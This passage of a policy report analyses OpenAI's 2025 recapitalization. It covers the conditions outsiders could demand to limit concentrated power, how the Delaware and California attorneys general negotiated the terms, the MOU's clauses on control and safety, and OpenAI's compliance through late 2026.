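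A public or charitable equity stake spreads the profits. Paying the dividends directly to citizens would partly address the worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' work. But a stake does little to change who controls the developer. At OpenAI, control doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. A government that owns shares also gains from the developer's dominance, which creates a conflict of interest if it is supposed to regulate the company. Equity is also an expensive concession to ask for. At the $300 billion valuation at which SoftBank invested in OpenAI, each 1% was worth $3 billion, or three-quarters of the roughly $4 billion that the illustrative calculation above gave as the most OpenAI should have conceded.

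### Comparing the conditions

The scores in the table are judgements, and they assume competent drafting.

| Condition | What it prevents | Can outsiders verify it? | Cost to the developer | Transactions that could carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent power to appoint and remove directors | Unremovable leader: strong | Mostly; the charter is public, but personal ties are harder to see | Low for the business, high for its leaders | Recapitalization, early funding round |
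| Expiry date for founder control | Unremovable leader: moderate, and only after the date | Yes, from the charter | Low at first, high for founders later | Funding round, listing |
| Notice and veto on a change of control | Takeover by a worse owner: strong | Yes for share sales; less so for licences and hiring | Low until a buyer appears | Recapitalization, funding round, foreign investment review |
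| Disclosure of internal capabilities and users | Exclusive use: moderate; secret arrangements with a government: moderate | Only if an auditor can inspect the records | Low to medium | Recapitalization, large funding round |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalties: moderate | Partly; auditors need the training data | Medium, including security risks | Recapitalization, large funding round |
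| Protection for whistleblowers | Exclusive use and hidden loyalties: moderate, weaker as staff numbers fall | Partly; contracts are easy to check, retaliation is not | Low | Almost any negotiated transaction |
| Limits on exclusive supply | Market dominance: strong; union with a government: moderate | Yes; customers who are refused will complain | Medium to high | Merger clearance, supplier financing |
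| Public or charitable equity stake | Concentrated wealth: moderate; concentrated control: weak | Yes, from the share register | High | Recapitalization, government financing |

Conditions that do little harm to a business can still be hard to obtain if they threaten its leaders. Giving the board the power to dismiss the chief executive does shareholders little harm and may even reassure them. But the chief executive is often the person negotiating, and has the most to lose. Leaders are therefore likely to guard their own control, as Altman did against Musk by Khosla's account, and to offer outsiders money or safety measures first.

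It is also unclear which route deserves the most attention. Hadshar wrote in *New 80k problem profile* that people often work on measures that help against only one kind of threat, without knowing how the threats compare in importance. This is a reason to ask for several conditions that each take little bargaining power, rather than using all of it on one. An outsider with modest bargaining power might ask for disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a veto on changes of control. An outsider whose consent the developer cannot replace should also ask for independent power over the board, which is rarely available later.

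### Safety conditions and conditions on power

Safety conditions reduce the risk that an AI system does harm its developer didn't intend, through a malfunction or a customer's misuse, while conditions on power reduce the risk that the people in charge use a working system against everyone else. A condition limits power if it would still constrain owners who had bad intentions and whose technology worked exactly as they wished. An expiry date for founder control would constrain such owners without making any model safer, whereas testing whether a model would help a customer make a biological weapon usually wouldn't constrain them. Audits for hidden loyalties and protection for whistleblowers serve both purposes.

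Limiting the concentration of power can conflict with safety. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities if only one company had them. The Stimson Center says restricting access to Mythos may have been right temporarily, but objects that continued restrictions let a few companies and agencies decide who may use advanced AI.

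A committee that can halt any release, like the one OpenAI agreed to, makes releases safer but could also give the company's leaders more power. It can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but unless the halt also covers internal use, the leaders can keep using a system that nobody else is allowed to have. A six-month halt would give them a private lead about as long as the one Lambert estimates closed models have over open ones.

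The committee's members also become powerful. They can only veto, which is far less power than directing the models, but a veto over products worth billions is valuable and they could trade it. A faction on the committee might hold up a release until the chief executive appointed its allies. Whoever selects the members shares this power. If the chief executive selects them, they will probably never stop him, and their approval will make his decisions look independently reviewed.

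Much of this can be fixed. A halt should cover internal use, except for the work needed to make the model safe, and should lapse after perhaps ninety days unless the committee votes to renew it. The committee should give its reasons in writing to more than one outside body. Different institutions should appoint its members for fixed terms. It should have no say over which customers get early access, since that would let it hand out favors. Such a committee would hinder leaders who wanted to abuse a working model, because people they had not chosen could take it away. If the committee can stop only public releases, or if the leaders choose its members, it is only a safety condition, and outsiders who want to limit the leaders' power must still bargain for something else. Even a well-designed committee depends on disclosure, since it can't enforce a halt on internal use without knowing who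 is using the model.

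## How attorneys general obtained conditions from OpenAI

US states make their attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for suing a charity's directors if they misuse its assets. A company's shareholders can bring such a suit themselves, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are usually too scattered to go to court. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a charity meant to benefit everyone, so that state's attorney general represents "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

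### What the law allowed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, draws her authority largely from court decisions. Delaware Courts (2026) describe protecting a charity's beneficiaries as a long-standing common-law responsibility of her office, citing the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). In that case, Fred Kirby led both his family's charitable foundation and the Alleghany Corporation, whose shares made up most of the foundation's wealth. In 1985 the foundation swapped its Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned, without hiring an investment bank to check the price. The then attorney general challenged the swap and lost. The court held that even if the directors had a conflict of interest, the deal was fundamentally fair to the foundation and did not jeopardize its charitable goals.

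OpenAI's restructuring raised a similar problem because the directors deciding what the nonprofit should accept for its interest in the business also oversaw the business. One of them, Sam Altman, was also its chief executive. If Jennings had sued, OpenAI could have defended itself as the Kirbys did, by showing that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyze the transaction, so she would at least have had her own evidence about the price.

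California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could rely on statutes as well. The *Uniform Supervision Of Trustees For Charitable Purposes Act* (2009) covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California. It lets the attorney general investigate their transactions, compel people to testify and produce documents, and go to court up to ten years after a violation. Bonta could therefore have sued as late as 2029 over OpenAI's creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. Under California's *Government Code section 12598*, he can also recover his costs from the defendants in such a case. In practice, these powers clearly covered OpenAI's nonprofit, since OpenAI (2025) told a court that it had registered in California and had its principal place of business there.

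Neither attorney general had a formal veto. California has a statute for nonprofits that sell hospitals and other health facilities, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that it didn't apply to an AI company. To stop the restructuring, the attorneys general would have had to persuade a judge. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a group of nonprofits and unions, lists the court orders they wanted: a halt to the restructuring, a full valuation of the charity's assets, and the transfer of those assets to independent nonprofits.

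It is hard to say how much of this a court would have granted. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that, according to legal experts, OpenAI needed to prove that restructuring would advance its mission. If a court had agreed, OpenAI would have struggled to defend a plan under which the nonprofit gave up control of the technology it existed to guide. If the court had asked mainly whether the exchange was fair, as in the Kirby case, OpenAI could have responded by giving the nonprofit more shares. The attorneys general therefore had a stronger case on control than on price, which may help explain why they obtained more on control.

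OpenAI also had a possible defense against California under the internal affairs doctrine, which holds that the law of the state where a corporation was formed governs relations among its directors, officers and owners. That defense would have made Delaware law more important but still have left Delaware's attorney general able to act, so both attorneys general benefited from working together.

### From the first plan to the reversal

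Since 2019, the nonprofit's board had controlled a for-profit arm that capped what investors and employees could earn, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Bonta may have started earlier, since he says in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half by October 2025.

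OpenAI set out its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general would have lost most of their oversight of the business, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have been in charge.

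Jennings disclosed her review three days later in a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025). Musk's side welcomed the review but told the court it had come too late to protect him (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025).

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It kept the new corporation with ordinary shares and the removal of the profit caps, the two parts of the plan that investors cared about most. Jennings's office says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers also said the board had decided after talks with both offices and with unnamed civic leaders.

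OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes former OpenAI employees. Because nearly the same people sat on both boards, those rights would protect the people already in charge from outside shareholders.

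Leaving control with the nonprofit also helped OpenAI argue about price, because buyers normally pay extra for control and OpenAI could now say that nobody was buying it. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and said that even a genuine bid would be irrelevant because control was not changing hands.

### What changed between May and October

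The May plan left much undecided. OpenAI's lawyers said directors would have the usual duty in a public benefit corporation, to balance the mission against other interests. They promised the nonprofit a "substantial" stake but gave no figure.

The attorneys general pressed further over the summer, while OpenAI faced public anger about deaths linked to ChatGPT. In September they told the board in a letter that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this, according to Obsolete. OpenAI formally notified Bonta of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. A deputy signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on his behalf on 27 October. Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the transaction immediately.

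The table compares the four stages. It draws on the campaigners' own comparison and on OpenAI's letter of May 2025.

| | Structure since 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors, can remove them and must consent to major changes | As in May, plus a safety committee that can halt releases |
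| What directors must put first | The mission | A balance of interests | A balance of interests | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's economic claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | "Substantial", with no figure | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
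| Oversight by attorneys general | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit's control | Through the nonprofit's control and the new agreements |

The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions is probably the clearest gain from the last five months of negotiation, because in May OpenAI's lawyers had described a general balancing of interests. A lawyer in Jennings's office also called the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, "one of the key concessions that we got". The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain cautions that OpenAI didn't write that promise into the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

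Most of these late gains are safety conditions. The nonprofit's right to appoint the directors, which does the most of any condition to limit power concentration, was already in the May plan. The overlap between the two boards weakens this right, and the attorneys general did little to reduce that overlap.

Bonta also used some of his bargaining power for California's economy. The agreement opens with recitals about jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment keeps both headquarters in the state. That commitment arguably protects the charity too, by keeping it under California's supervision. But the thousands of jobs in San Francisco benefit Californians in particular, even though the charity's beneficiaries live everywhere.

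### The campaign and OpenAI's reply

Many of the petitioners belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits. They filed their petition on 9 April 2025, while the December plan was still in force. They argued that the nonprofit had shown it couldn't protect its assets when its board dismissed Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back. They would accept only a separate charity with an independent board. Their model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

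Later in April, former OpenAI employees and AI experts, including some Nobel laureates, instead urged both attorneys general to block the plan in the Not For Private Gain open letter (Konnath, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Workers, Nobel Laureates Back Musk OpenAI Fight*). They wanted the existing nonprofit to remain in charge of the technology. A second letter, on 12 May, objected that the revised plan still weakened the nonprofit's control.

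OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May. They argued that the charity's assets consisted mainly of its equity in the for-profit arm, which it still held, and that it had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019. They said nonprofits may lawfully own profitable businesses and cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. They also argued that the requested remedies were unjustified because the petitioners assumed a loss of control that was no longer planned.

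OpenAI's lawyers called it a misconception that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was accurate when they wrote on 15 May but unfair to the petitioners, who had correctly described the December plan. OpenAI had abandoned that plan only ten days earlier. The reply is also weak on independence. The lawyers described the nonprofit as stronger since 2023, with five new directors and better conflict-of-interest rules, but they gave no reason to think that the board could now dismiss Altman.

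Two competitors joined the opposition. Meta wrote to Bonta that the conversion would "flout the law", according to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. Musk asked for relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name, and Bonta's office refused in April 2025. Both stood to gain if OpenAI struggled to raise money, which is a reason to check their claims carefully, but charities with nothing to gain made some of the same legal arguments.

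OpenAI used Musk's involvement against its other critics. Its lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners' arguments echoed those of competitors. In October 2025 several nonprofits reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed them in its litigation with Musk, asking about their funding and any links to him. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in learning whether a competitor was paying for the campaign against it. But answering a subpoena from a company of OpenAI's size is expensive for a small nonprofit, and the prospect may discourage others from speaking to a regulator during the next review.

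### Who can claim the outcome?

The attorneys general have the best claim to having changed OpenAI's plan. They were the only critics whose refusal could have delayed the transaction past SoftBank's deadline, and OpenAI acknowledged that it changed the plan after talking to them. They also obtained the later safety terms by negotiating directly with the company. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers had reserved objections to the scope of Bonta's powers. By November, after the attorneys general had agreed to the transaction, the lawyers were accusing Musk of trying to "usurp" the two states' authority, according to *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025).

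The campaigners' influence is harder to measure. The petition and the open letter both arrived within four weeks of the May reversal, but Jennings had by then been reviewing the plan for six months. The petitioners did not get their main demand, an independent charity, though the letter's signatories came closer to getting what they wanted. Attorneys general in both states are elected, and the campaign probably made it politically riskier for them to let the first plan through. It also gave their offices free legal research on a question that few lawyers had studied.

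Musk probably helped the attorneys general in ways he didn't intend. His bid gave OpenAI's leaders a reason of their own to keep voting control with the nonprofit, and it put a public price on the charity's assets. The nonprofit's reported stake in January 2025 was $30 billion, about 9% of the $340 billion valuation then under discussion. Musk's bid was about 29% of the same figure, and the nonprofit ended up with 26%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but any attorney general would have found it awkward to accept $30 billion after someone had offered three times as much. Meta's letter seems to have mattered least, since Bonta already had the same arguments from people with no commercial interest.

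Obsolete attributes more of the outcome to OpenAI itself. It argues that OpenAI got most of what it had wanted from the start, and that the public mistook a modest change for a victory because the nonprofit nominally stayed in control. The attorneys general could have gone to court but chose not to. At the time, OpenAI had many lobbyists, and its executives were privately discussing leaving California. This argument is persuasive about the profit caps, which OpenAI removed completely, but less so about control, because the December plan would have left public officials little say over the business.

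### Was the charity paid enough?

The nonprofit gave up its right to a small share of ordinary profits and all profits above the caps. In return, it received 26% of the company and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Whether the exchange was fair depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

Let V be the company's eventual value and C the value at which all the caps would have taken effect. If V is larger than C, then roughly:

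old claim = 0.02 × C + (V − C)

new claim = 0.26 × V + the warrant

When V is below C, the old claim is worth only about 2% of V, so the nonprofit is far better off with 26%. Without the warrant, the two claims are equal when V is about 1.32 times C. Above that point, each extra dollar of value adds a dollar to the old claim and 26 cents to the new one.

OpenAI had not disclosed the caps by November 2025, so any figure for C is a guess. Suppose C was $1 trillion, and OpenAI would end up worth either $500 billion, as at the recapitalization, or $5 trillion. Suppose also that the warrant would be worth $500 billion at the $5 trillion valuation, which is in line with a report in The Information that the warrant could bring the nonprofit hundreds of billions at that valuation.

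| Eventual value of OpenAI | Old claim | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,020 billion | $1,800 billion |

On these assumptions, the old claim was worth more if OpenAI had more than a 5% chance of reaching $5 trillion. If C was $3 trillion instead, the chance would have needed to exceed 32%. Whether the charity was undersold therefore depends heavily on C, which the public has never seen.

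Critics have indirect evidence that the caps were valuable. Obsolete argues that investors would probably not have fought to remove the caps unless they saw a real chance of reaching them. Using estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, it describes a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and the caps would have sent almost all of that to the nonprofit. The caps would then also have limited the concentration of wealth much more than a 26% stake would.

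OpenAI responds that the old structure put off investors, which made any such value harder to reach. The calculation above ignores this. If the restructuring made the $5 trillion outcome more likely, the nonprofit could be better off with a smaller share of it. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that the caps were much of an obstacle, since investors could still earn a hundred times their money. But later investors may have had lower caps, and investors sometimes turn down a structure because it is unfamiliar.

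A second dispute is over whether the nonprofit should have been paid for control. Mowshowitz, who calls the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, thinks control alone entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, before counting any profits above the caps. OpenAI would reply that the nonprofit didn't sell control. But the nonprofit did give up its power to manage the business directly and to put the mission first in every decision. It should have been paid something for that, though probably less than the full price of control.

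The attorneys general have published little that would help the public check whether the nonprofit's stake was fairly priced. Jennings's announcement contains no valuation from Moelis. Bonta's agreement relies on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, but doesn't show the calculation. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen had asked both to reject a $100 billion stake. The final stake is larger, at $130 billion, but a stake's dollar value rises with the company's valuation, so it reveals little about whether the nonprofit's percentage share is fair.

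### Two verdicts

Not For Private Gain calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the power to halt a release. But it says the restructuring as a whole plainly doesn't advance the charitable mission. It criticizes the terms for letting directors weigh profit in other decisions, such as those about lobbying, and for ending the nonprofit's reserved right to govern artificial general intelligence. It also raises a concern about the warrant, which gives the charity more shares if the company grows tenfold in 15 years. The charity therefore has a financial reason to prefer speed, yet one of its committees decides whether to halt releases.

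Members of EyesOnOpenAI were much more critical. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", since the same people could sit on both boards. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said nothing meaningful had changed, because the for-profit company still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

The two groups agree on most of the facts but compare the result with different plans. The attorneys general won back real legal powers for the nonprofit compared with the December plan, but they let OpenAI take away the largest potential source of income and much of the control that the charity had under the 2019 structure. The campaigners who wanted an independent charity have the better case on the boards, because fixing the overlap would have done OpenAI little commercial harm.

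Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap was less serious because the nonprofit's directors still owe a legal duty to its mission, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty. Bonta kept his right to do so. His promise not to object applies only if OpenAI gave him complete and accurate information, and the agreement reserves all his other rights.

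## What the OpenAI agreements require and how they have been kept

The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promises only as far as the wording allows. The memorandum of understanding (MOU) from the California Attorney General (2025) contains 21 numbered commitments, followed by the state's promise not to object and some legal terms. Delaware's statement of no objection has counterparts to 19 of them, judging by the cross-references in a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026). The other two concern OpenAI's headquarters and the charity's assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice summarized its list in eight points for the public.

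Seven of the 21 commitments concern control of the company (clauses 2, 7, 14, 15, 16, 19 and 20), though several of these are weak. Five concern safety (8 to 12), and six concern the charity's mission, duties and resources (3 to 6, 13 and 21). Clauses 17 and 18 require reports and meetings, and clause 1 keeps the headquarters in the state. Some clauses could go under two headings, but about a third concern control on any reasonable count.

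### Control of the company

Under clause 2, the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, using its special Class N shares. It can also remove them, but the MOU doesn't call that power "sole". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, also lets shareholders, by a two-thirds vote, remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months.

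If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% stake can't by itself block a shareholder vote to remove directors, but its opponents would need about 90% of all the other shares. They would need about 86% if the Foundation's stake has fallen to 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain estimates it would if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 bought new shares. Shareholders can therefore remove a director for putting the mission ahead of profit, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

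A bigger gap is that the MOU explicitly lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation can appoint directors and use its approval rights only while it holds those shares, and most of its directors also sit on the board of the company that would be free of its control. An attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the charity. They would struggle to defend giving up control for nothing, but the Kirby case suggests that selling it at a price an investment bank had called fair would be easier to defend.

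Under Clause 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, merge, sell material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly hurts the Class N holder, or to create new shares that vote for directors, except Class B shares issued in acquisitions. The list doesn't mention licences, government contracts or funding rounds. OpenAI Group could therefore give one company or ministry exclusive use of its best model without asking the Foundation, unless the deal amounted to a sale of material assets or raised a safety issue.

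### Safety decisions and halted releases

Clause 8 contains the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. The rule covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides, but the MOU doesn't otherwise define a safety or security matter. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't published its own interpretation.

This gives whoever classifies a decision a lot of discretion. Suppose executives want to keep a new model to themselves for six months and use it to develop products. The board could treat this as a safety decision, in which only the mission counts, or as a business decision, in which directors may weigh profit. Most of the directors making that choice would sit on both boards.

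Clause 9 keeps the SSC in the Foundation. It also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions, consistent with practice before the recapitalization. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI hasn't published it. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but doesn't have to publish it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the resolution and the contract.

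Clause 10 bars the SSC's chair from OpenAI Group's board but lets him attend all of its meetings and see the same information as its directors. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The other committee members may sit on both boards. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reported that OpenAI had to add two independent directors to the committee. The published terms are weaker, requiring two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, of whom only the chair has to be on the committee.

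Under clause 11, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a release. This gives the committee strong power over products, but that power may not extend to internal use. The committee could argue that it oversees development as well as release, and that restricting a model's use inside the company is also a safety measure. OpenAI could answer that halting a release is the most drastic measure listed in the clause.

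### No rule on who may use the strongest models

None of the 21 commitments addresses who inside OpenAI may use its most capable models, for what purpose, or with which safeguards switched off. A chief executive could keep an unreleased model for his own use and still comply with every commitment, as long as nobody treated this as a safety matter.

In September 2026 Sam Altman warned of power concentrating in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI's policy agenda lists "democratization" as the first of its five principles (OpenAI (2026)). In the OpenAI Charter, which clause 4 requires OpenAI Group to publish, the company promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". That promise is the closest either agreement comes to addressing concentrated power. Delaware's version says OpenAI Group will use the Charter's principles in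 carrying out its mission, but a principle as general as this one is hard to enforce.

OpenAI's other policies only partly fill the gap. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to develop or release, applies to models used internally, but OpenAI can rewrite it. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, that policy mostly covers models deployed outside the company.

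The Foundation could do more with the powers it already has. Clause 13 entitles it to whatever staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and its own board makes the final decision if OpenAI Group disagrees. The board could use this clause to demand a regular record of who uses the strongest models and how, but it has no obligation to do so.

### What the states can learn and delay

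OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission (clause 17). Delaware law doesn't require public benefit corporations to report publicly, so this is a gain, although the clause doesn't specify what the report must contain. Under clause 18, senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet him twice a year. OpenAI must also give his office timely information about its operations.

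Clause 19 gives the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move out of California. The clause doesn't give the state a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court, with about three weeks to prepare.

Under clause 20, a notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the material facts, so an incomplete one doesn't start the notice period. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only for the transactions listed in clause 19. Taxpayers therefore bear the cost of investigating a safety failure. For the listed transactions, the Foundation pays even when the company proposed the deal, although the Foundation is the charity the state is trying to protect.

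Clause 19 doesn't mention stock listings, so OpenAI could go public without giving this notice if the listing didn't change control or the Class N rights.

### Compliance to December 2026

Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment in September 2026. The table updates those findings with later events. "Kept in form" means that OpenAI did what the wording requires but achieved little of the commitment's apparent purpose.

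| Commitment | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California (1) | Kept | Both remain in San Francisco |
| Foundation appoints and removes directors (2) | Kept in form | It still holds the Class N shares, but nine of its eleven directors sit on both boards |
| Mission unchanged, Charter published (3, 4) | Kept | No known change to the legal mission; a tax form's wording did change |
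| Foundation's prior approval (7) | Unknown | No sign that OpenAI Group acted without it |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions (8) | Disputed | The rule is in the certificate; California alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety |
| SSC can delay or halt releases (11) | Kept | The committee formally requested two delays |
| SSC oversees model development (9) | Unknown | Its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack isn't public |
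| Reduce risks to teenagers and others (12) | Disputed | OpenAI added protections; at least eight states are suing over harm from ChatGPT |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation (13) | Unknown | No public evidence by September of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Second director on the Foundation's board only (14) | Kept | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| Independent majority on OpenAI Group's board (15) | Disputed | Six of its nine directors have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
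| Conflict policies and independent committees (16) | Unknown | No public confirmation by September of who sits on the committees |
| Annual public report (17) | Unknown | None by September; the first was due around the end of October |
| Regular meetings (18) | Unknown | Neither side publishes when they meet or what they discuss |
| 21 days' notice and review costs (19, 20) | Unknown | No known event has required notice |
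| Training for directors on both boards (21) | Unknown | Nothing public |

Half of these rows are marked "unknown" because the agreements mostly require OpenAI to inform the attorneys general, who don't have to tell the public. The annual report is the main exception. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) shows what one might look like. It assesses the company against five goals and ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is still a self-assessment, but a similar commentary by Kolter would at least show what the SSC had done.

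Kolter gave some of that information in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that OpenAI hadn't pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee's power works for releases. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee had delayed and why, since a committee can easily get a company to accept short delays that do little harm to its business.

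### The second independent director and the *Report Card*

In October 2026 critics of the agreement published an *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document that grades the company's first year under it. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had petitioned for an independent charity, is probably the publisher. The *Report Card* says its writers wrote to Bonta in May 2026, the same month EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced a letter urging him to revisit the deal.

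The *Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but says it missed their intent. It criticizes the Foundation for adding Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, "at the last minute", after the Hugging Face attack had drawn public criticism, though he joined about seven weeks before the deadline. California's text requires a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board. If that means someone already on the board in October 2025, one of the directors who sat on both boards should have given up a seat. Delaware's version requires two directors without seats on OpenAI Group's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies it.

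The appointment changes the voting only slightly. Replacing anyone would take six of the Foundation's eleven directors, so Christiano and Kolter would need the votes of four directors who sit on both boards. They can still ask for documents, record objections and take concerns to an attorney general, which may matter more than their votes.

Two of the *Report Card*'s safety claims go too far. It says the MOU requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly, but clause 13 only requires OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably requests. The concern about staffing is sound, because part-time directors can't closely monitor a company with thousands of employees. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026 and had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and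 that OpenAI Group is the part that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, but he didn't mention the oversight that both agreements assign to the Foundation.

The *Report Card*'s summary also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But according to the report's details, OpenAI dissolved them over about two years, and the four include the Superalignment team, which it disbanded in 2024, before the restructuring.

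### Directors' outside interests

Clause 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. They can't be employees or managers, and they can't have a relationship that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgement, so the board decides whether its own members are independent.

The answer depends heavily on the test. Altman is the only employee among the nine, so eight would pass a test based on employment alone. Not For Private Gain lists business ties for six of them, including Altman:

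- Altman has invested in companies that deal with OpenAI, among them the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and the bank BNY, both customers.

If each of these ties disqualified a director, only three of the nine would be independent and OpenAI would be in breach. That test seems too strict, since a bank that buys software doesn't necessarily gain when OpenAI takes risks. Sierra's business and Ogunlesi's fund are more troubling, because both could benefit from faster AI development. OpenAI classifies some directors with such ties as independent but hadn't explained its standard by September 2026. Either attorney general could reasonably ask for it.

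The *Report Card* goes further and alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Citing documents from Musk's lawsuit, it says OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the MOU, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares in Cerebras. It puts Altman's stake in Helion at about $1.7 billion, and his combined stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at over $2 billion.

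These holdings create serious conflicts of interest, but owning shares in a supplier doesn't prove self-dealing. The critics would also need to show that the shareholders influenced the decision, or that OpenAI paid too much. Clause 16 requires a policy on conflicts of interest. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing that policy and a record of which directors stayed out of which decisions.

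### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

US charities state their mission each year in a public tax form. OpenAI's form for 2022 said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, says only that the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit scholar who reported the change in Business Standard saw it as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. The *Report Card* also says OpenAI removed safety from its mission.

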